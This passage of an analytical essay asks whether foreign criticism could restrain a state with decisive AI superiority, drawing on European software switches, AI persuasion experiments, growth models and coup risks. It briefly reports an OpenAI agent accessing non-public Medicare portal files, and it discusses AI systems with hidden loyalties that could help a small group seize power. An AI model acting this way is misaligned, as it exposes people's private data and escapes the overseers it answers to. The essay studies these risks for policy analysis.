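American companies also dominate cloud computing, which most businesses need in order to use AI. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the European market. European providers held 15 percent, the same share as in 2022. The estimate predates the latest changes, but it shows no sign of a retreat from American suppliers in the first months after the sanctions on Khan.

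Microsoft continued to expand in Britain. Milward told the committee that the company had committed about £23 billion there in the autumn of 2025, compared with about £2.5 billion in its previous large investment. He gave this evidence weeks after President Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland, and said the investment would continue even though a technology agreement between Britain and the United States was suspended. The investment reflects what Microsoft expects to sell to British customers, and that expectation could be wrong.

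A bad reputation may still have slowed the growth in sales. Customers have also obtained better terms. Milward said that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts, had set up new oversight of its services in the European Union, and offered a version of its cloud that can run for a time without a connection. NL Times reports that Microsoft also offered to keep a copy of its source code in Switzerland, but quotes a Dutch expert who thought this was of no use to customers.

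Microsoft, not the American government, pays for these assurances, so they restrain Washington only if the company lobbies it successfully. Some governments have tried to use this connection by warning American officials in talks that sanctions on the whole Court would also hurt American companies. Washington was still preparing those sanctions in September 2026.

### An apology in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) accessed non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing that its response had been "not good enough".

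Public exposure therefore led OpenAI to admit fault, which is more than critics of great powers usually get. But the admission required little of the company, which may have hoped it would limit the damage, as an apology did in the Paris Agreement experiment. Whether the company handles the next incident differently will be a better test.

The target was a company, and that probably explains much of the result. OpenAI wants Australian customers and needs Australian officials to trust its products. If it had refused to answer questions, Parliament could have passed laws that affected its business. Australia has no such power over the United States, which depends on it much less.

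Other countries may therefore find it easier to influence a leading AI state's companies than the state itself, but only if that state lets them. At the British hearing, the MP Antonia Bance said that the American administration often treats foreign rules for online services as an attack on American exporters. If Washington responds to such rules with tariffs, a small country that wants to discipline an American AI company also has to confront the American government.

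### Reputation, industrial policy or fear of being cut off

Some of the European effort would have happened whatever the United States did. Germany's interior ministry founded ZenDiS in 2022, when Joe Biden was president. Schleswig-Holstein decided to leave Microsoft in April 2024, before Trump's re-election, and expected to save money on licences. A ZenDiS spokesman told DW that all data in American databases was potentially at risk. Europeans have worried about this since at least 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much foreign data American intelligence agencies collected.

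Industrial policy explains the Court's decision less well, because a court has no software industry to promote. The Swiss are testing a German product, which doesn't obviously help their own companies either. Both cases fit better with a fear of being cut off. Liam Byrne, who chaired the British hearing, expressed this fear when he asked whether the White House might one day suspend cloud services as it now imposes tariffs. In an interview with Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, suggests that Washington may see its treatment of the Court as a pilot. If other governments suspect the same, switching software gives them some protection against being cut off.

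Losing customers who fear being cut off is still a reputational cost in the sense treaty scholars use. Customers saw what happened to Khan, came to see the United States as a less reliable supplier, and took some of their business elsewhere. There is much less evidence that anyone left Microsoft to punish the United States for harming other people, which is what human rights campaigners would need. A state could therefore keep most of its foreign customers while committing serious abuses, as long as it never threatened their supply.

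Fear can also make a state spend heavily without any change in reputation. The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In May 2024 China set up a fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry, its third such fund in ten years. The first two began before the restrictions, so ambition explains part of the spending. China was also responding to an actual cut-off as well as a possible one.

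So far the losses have not restrained the United States. It sanctioned more of the Court's officials after Khan's email stopped working, and by September 2026 it was preparing measures against the whole institution and urging NATO allies to leave the Court. Now that the Court has changed its software, American companies have less business there to protect, so the United States has less to lose by going further. But the change also reduces the harm the United States can do by withdrawing American software. If enough customers make the same change, threats to cut them off will be much less effective.

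That is easier with office software than with AI. The Court could adopt openDesk because free programs for writing documents and sending email have existed for decades. Advanced AI models need expensive chips and data centres, and Milward told MPs that Britain would do better to adopt AI quickly than to try to replicate them. Dan Aldridge, an MP on the committee, said Britain had "missed the boat on proprietary sovereign AI."

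## What decisive AI superiority would change

Foreign customers can still leave an American supplier, even if an AI model is harder to replace than a word processor. They might lose that choice if one state gained decisive AI superiority, a lead in AI so large that no other state or coalition could resist the state that held it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

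No state has decisive AI superiority, so nobody can observe how such a state would behave. The best we can do is ask how AI would change each of the five steps from criticism to restraint.

### How close the followers are

The United States is ahead in AI by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. In October of that year, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

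Other estimates of the American lead over China differ. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. A small difference in scores can take months to close, so these estimates conflict less than they seem to.

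Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag might grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had improved their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

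Public tests may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. But a rival that is eight months behind instead of four can still arm itself, sabotage data centres and form alliances. Russia and China also have nuclear missiles that can reach American cities. An AI lead would be decisive only if its holder could turn it into something like a reliable defence against those missiles, or an economy far larger than any other. The American government would also need control over the most advanced models, which belong to private companies.

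### Finding out and denying it

AI could help outsiders expose abuses. Researchers documented the camps in Xinjiang partly from satellite images and construction tenders, and AI would let a small human rights group search far more of both. It could also translate testimony and work out where videos were filmed.

The same technology could help a government hide abuses. The world learned about Abu Ghraib because a soldier gave investigators photographs. A prison that relied on machines would employ fewer people who might do the same. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* similarly argues that once AI systems do the research, no humans will know enough to leak technical secrets, and that preventing leaks by AI systems will be easier. This argument assumes the systems reliably obey their owners.

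A government can also claim that genuine evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". According to the Brennan Center, they expect such lies to become more believable as people learn how realistic fakes can be.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read text or watched video about a real scandal involving an American politician. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

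These lies raised support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations after text reports, a modest but useful gain. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. The lies also won more support than silence or an apology did. When there was video, they raised support in only one of four tests.

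The result for video may be out of date, because the experiments ended in November 2022 and AI can now make much more convincing videos. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain from lying, but only if the audience trusts the fact-checker. The scandals tested were embarrassing remarks by individual politicians, whereas a government accused of running secret prisons would have to explain away buildings, flights and missing people.

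### Winning the argument

Even when nobody disputes the facts, shaming works only if the audience judges the conduct wrong. AI could influence that judgement because it can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group,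 and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message and replied at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

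In the fourth experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

A state with the best AI could use it to defend its conduct to foreigners in their own languages. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also influence public debates by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. When someone in Brazil asks an American chatbot about an American war, the answer already depends on how the company trained the chatbot.

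AI persuasion may have only limited effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Those participants had agreed to take part, and their conversations had typically lasted 14 minutes. A foreign ministry cannot easily get millions of hostile strangers to agree to such conversations. Critics can also use AI, and open models would give them systems only months behind the best, although decisive superiority could make that gap much wider.

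Nobody in these experiments defended a foreign government's abuses. People may argue with a chatbot more calmly about housing policy than about the bombing of their relatives.

### What it would cost partners to object

Partners who disapprove must then decide whether to withhold anything. Some European institutions have begun replacing American software because they fear a cut-off. That fear could grow much stronger if countries came to use American AI for hospitals, tax collection, factories and air defence. A government could survive losing American AI if it added 1 percent to the country's output, but if it added 30 percent, few governments would risk losing it to protest how people elsewhere are treated.

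Open models limit this dependence. The United States cannot take back a model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded, so a ministry cut off today would still have a model some months out of date, if it had enough chips to run it. That lag would matter more if AI progress became much faster, because a model a few months old might not be able to defend a network against the newest attacks.

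Partners may keep some influence if the leader's AI depends on their factories. Forethought imagines American AI systems that teach German workers to build robots with existing German machines. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several American companies competed for this business, but a single supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of them. It could also more easily threaten to cut off service, particularly if the American government controlled it.

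A partner that fears becoming helpless may also cut its ties with the leading state sooner, while it still has some strength. But once the lead was decisive, a coalition would have to organise against an opponent that could probably discover its plans and punish the first country to join.

### How much the leader would still need

The United States currently depends on other countries to make advanced AI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. About 32 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for American organisations, 37 percent for Chinese ones and the rest elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. American AI companies also use revenue from foreign customers to help pay for their data centres.

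A few governments now control something scarce, as Turkey did in 2003, but their dependence on the United States limits how they can use it. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which has helped Washington restrict their sale to China. These governments' cooperation is therefore valuable, but they are unlikely to withhold it over human rights.

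Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how the leader might stop needing the others. In its simplest model, each country is isolated, and an economy of size Y₀ grows after t years to

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Forethought thinks growth might take roughly this form because AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output.

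Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. After 40 years the larger has reached 10 and the smaller about 1.7. After 49 years they have reached 100 and about 2, so the larger country's share of combined output has risen from 67 to 98 percent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50. Real growth would hit physical limits first, so the formula can describe only a limited period of growth.

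Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to succeed alone. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because a rise comparable to Britain's in the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70 percent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

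Cutting off trade would be very expensive at first, since the leader would have to recreate what companies such as ASML know. Forethought considers a case in which everyone's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader that kept more than half of total output could still outgrow the others, and it could reduce the damage by separating gradually.

Forethought's greatest doubt arises because others can copy a technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it, and most of the world's workers, factories and machines are outside the United States. A leader that wanted to maximize profit from its AI would sell it abroad, which would spread the technology. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to stop American companies from making these profitable sales. Forethought also notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

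If those economists are right, partners will keep much of their current influence. Even if the economists are wrong, the leader may need its partners until its own factories can replace theirs.

### Needing fewer people at home

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry in particular about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

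They are writing about the seizure of power within a country, but the same change would also make it easier to abuse foreigners. In the American torture case, an army captain, military lawyers and CIA officers all objected. None of them ended the programme alone, but Congress needed people like them to tell it what was happening. Machines that followed orders would not report abuses to Congress unless someone had designed them to.

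If machines fought its wars, the leading state would also lose fewer of its own soldiers. American deaths helped turn voters against the war in Iraq. A president who could occupy a country without such deaths would face less opposition, even if just as many foreigners died.

None of this abolishes elections or courts. AI could even make oversight easier by helping a congressional committee read millions of pages of military records. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, to check them for hidden loyalties and to avoid giving a few people exclusive access. Similar rules could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders and keep records that judges can inspect. Whether a government adopts such rules depends on the institutions it has before it gains the lead.

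If China held the lead in AI, there would be fewer domestic checks to preserve, because Chinese courts and legislators do not restrain the Communist Party now. The political damage at home from shaming would therefore depend mostly on public anger and disputes within the party.

### The condition for deterrence, with new numbers

The earlier condition for deterrence can combine these changes. The prospect of criticism deters an abuse if

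B < H + p·q·r·V·w

where B is the gain from the abuse and H the cost at home. The rest is the expected cost abroad: the chance of exposure (p), the share of partners who object (q), the chance that they withhold cooperation (r), its value (V) and the weight leaders give it (w).

The earlier example of a great power had r = 0.1 and V = 40. For a state with decisive AI superiority, halve both, because its partners would have more to lose and it would need them less. Keep B at 10, p at 0.8, q at 0.6 and w at 0.8, and suppose that voters, courts and legislators would impose a cost of 4. All these numbers are invented. The right-hand side is then

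4 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 20 × 0.8 ≈ 4.4

which is well below 10, so the state goes ahead. Nearly all of the 4.4 is the cost at home, and the expected cost abroad is only about 0.4. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Cost at home | Expected cost abroad | Total | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | No |
| Foreign cooperation has no value (V = 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | No |
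| V rises to 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.9 | No |
| V rises to 320 | 4 | 6.1 | 10.1 | Yes |
| No cost at home (H = 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| H rises to 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 10.4 | Yes |

The assumption about H matters most. To deter the abuse, H would have to rise from 4 to just over 9.6 (about two and a half times as high), or V from 20 to almost 313 (nearly sixteen times as high).

As in the earlier example, more publicity would do little abroad. Even if p, q and w were all 1, the expected penalty there would be only 0.05 × 20, or 1. AI's effects on concealment and persuasion would matter more at home, because voters and judges also have to learn of an abuse and object to it before they can penalize it.

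The partners could change the result by acting together. If r rose to 0.8, the expected cost abroad would be about 6.1, enough to deter the abuse. But a state that no coalition could resist would be well placed to keep them from acting together.

The numbers are also for a very tempting abuse. If it were worth only 4.2 to the leaders, the penalty at home would not deter them, but the additional 0.4 from abroad would. Reputation might therefore still prevent some abuses that leaders were nearly indifferent about committing.

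### While others can still resist

The condition describes a state that already has the lead. Reputation could matter much more before that, when other governments must decide whether to help that state or stop it. The Dutch can still refuse to sell chipmaking machines then, and rivals can still attack data centres. The leading state could lose the race as a result, so V might easily exceed 320.

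Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would probably sabotage any state that tried to gain unilateral dominance through AI, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as bombing data centres. The LessWrong reader thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. A state with a reputation for keeping its promises and leaving others alone would give other countries less reason to do either.

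But the protection could end once the leader no longer needs other states. Keohane argues that selfish governments keep promises because they want further agreements. A government that expects to need nobody in five years has this reason to behave well only until then. If its partners understand this, they can infer little from its good behaviour about what it will do afterwards. In Guzman's terms, they already expected it to comply while the sacrifice was small compared with what it stood to gain.

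Partners would have better reason to trust arrangements that left them able to resist. They might keep essential chip factories outside the leader's territory, or insist on inspectors in its data centres. Such measures are closer to what Grant and Keohane call negotiation constraints than to reputation. They would work only if the partners obtained them in time and the leader could not later get around them.

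### Why outsiders might trust a democracy

Writers who discuss a lead in AI by democracies say more about how to get it than about why everyone else should accept it. Forethought does suggest that the United States might be able to promise credibly not to violate other countries' sovereignty, and that others might then let it take a larger share of resources in space, but it does not explain how such a promise would work.

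Forethought also thinks American values would count against trying to outgrow every other country. Many Americans would dislike shutting fellow democracies out of trade and making the whole world, including their own country, poorer for the sake of dominance. Forethought finds it more plausible that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries together, by extending the current controls on AI chips. That would give the allies some protection but the excluded countries very little.

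The allies might also worry that they would be left behind next. Forethought imagines a world of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that its members might use AI to make binding commitments to one another. Shared ideology is less reassuring now that the United States, the leading democracy, has recently threatened allies with tariffs over Greenland.

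In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours giving democracies powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but wants limits on how they use it. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own people completely unacceptable, but finds it harder to draw the line on autonomous weapons because they have legitimate uses in defence. The firmest of these limits protect a democracy's own citizens, whereas a foreigner worried about how it might treat people abroad would care more about the weapons.

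Foreigners have some evidence from the United States, which was a democracy both when it invaded Iraq and tortured prisoners and when its courts and Congress restricted the torture. Citizens of allied countries may weigh these facts differently from other foreigners.

### Pride and institutions

Leaders may want respect for its own sake. Even a state that could take whatever it wanted could not force people to respect it sincerely, so decisive superiority might make its leaders value respect more. In the example above, they would have to value it at about 5.6 for it to deter the abuse.

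Kazakhstan's response to its trafficking rating suggests that the wish for respect can move a government, but Kazakhstan wanted to join a group of countries it admired. The leaders of a state above all others might care more about their own supporters or how historians would remember them, or they might enjoy being feared. We know little about how common each motive is, and a leader's personality would matter far more if no other country could correct their mistakes.

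Democratic institutions are a firmer reason for hope. With the numbers above, if courts, legislators and voters raised H to 10, the state would hold back no matter how little it needed foreigners. The American record on torture gives this some support, since Congress and the Supreme Court restricted a programme the president wanted to keep.

But that programme ran for about six years, and a government with much more capable AI could do far more in that time. Congress also kept Guantánamo open. Institutions protect foreigners only when enough citizens or judges choose to use them that way.

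### How far 2003 is a guide

The United States of 2003 is an obvious comparison, because it invaded Iraq despite foreign criticism. But some of its differences from a state with decisive AI superiority suggest that such a state would be less responsive to criticism, and others suggest that it would be more responsive.

The United States needed more help to invade and occupy Iraq in 2003 than a state with decisive AI superiority would. Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade from its territory changed the invasion plan, and the United States had to control Iraq with soldiers who could die and whose families could vote. Machines might let a state with decisive AI superiority do without foreign bases, foreign troops and even many of its own soldiers. In this respect, the Iraq war is probably too hopeful a guide to how much harder outsiders could make it for such a state to commit an abuse.

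American policy at the time of the invasion also threatened few states, as Lieber and Alexander pointed out. A state approaching decisive AI superiority would give every other government a reason to fear for its independence. Resistance could therefore come earlier and be far stronger than it was over Iraq, and we can learn little from 2003 about how it would go.

The damage of 2003 was also partly reversible, because Americans could elect a new president. An election might not be able to reverse the damage done by a state with a decisive lead. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the resources in space could make the lead permanent. If the government in charge then wanted to abuse its power, foreigners could not count on the next election to restore their influence, and its own citizens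 might not be able to vote it out.
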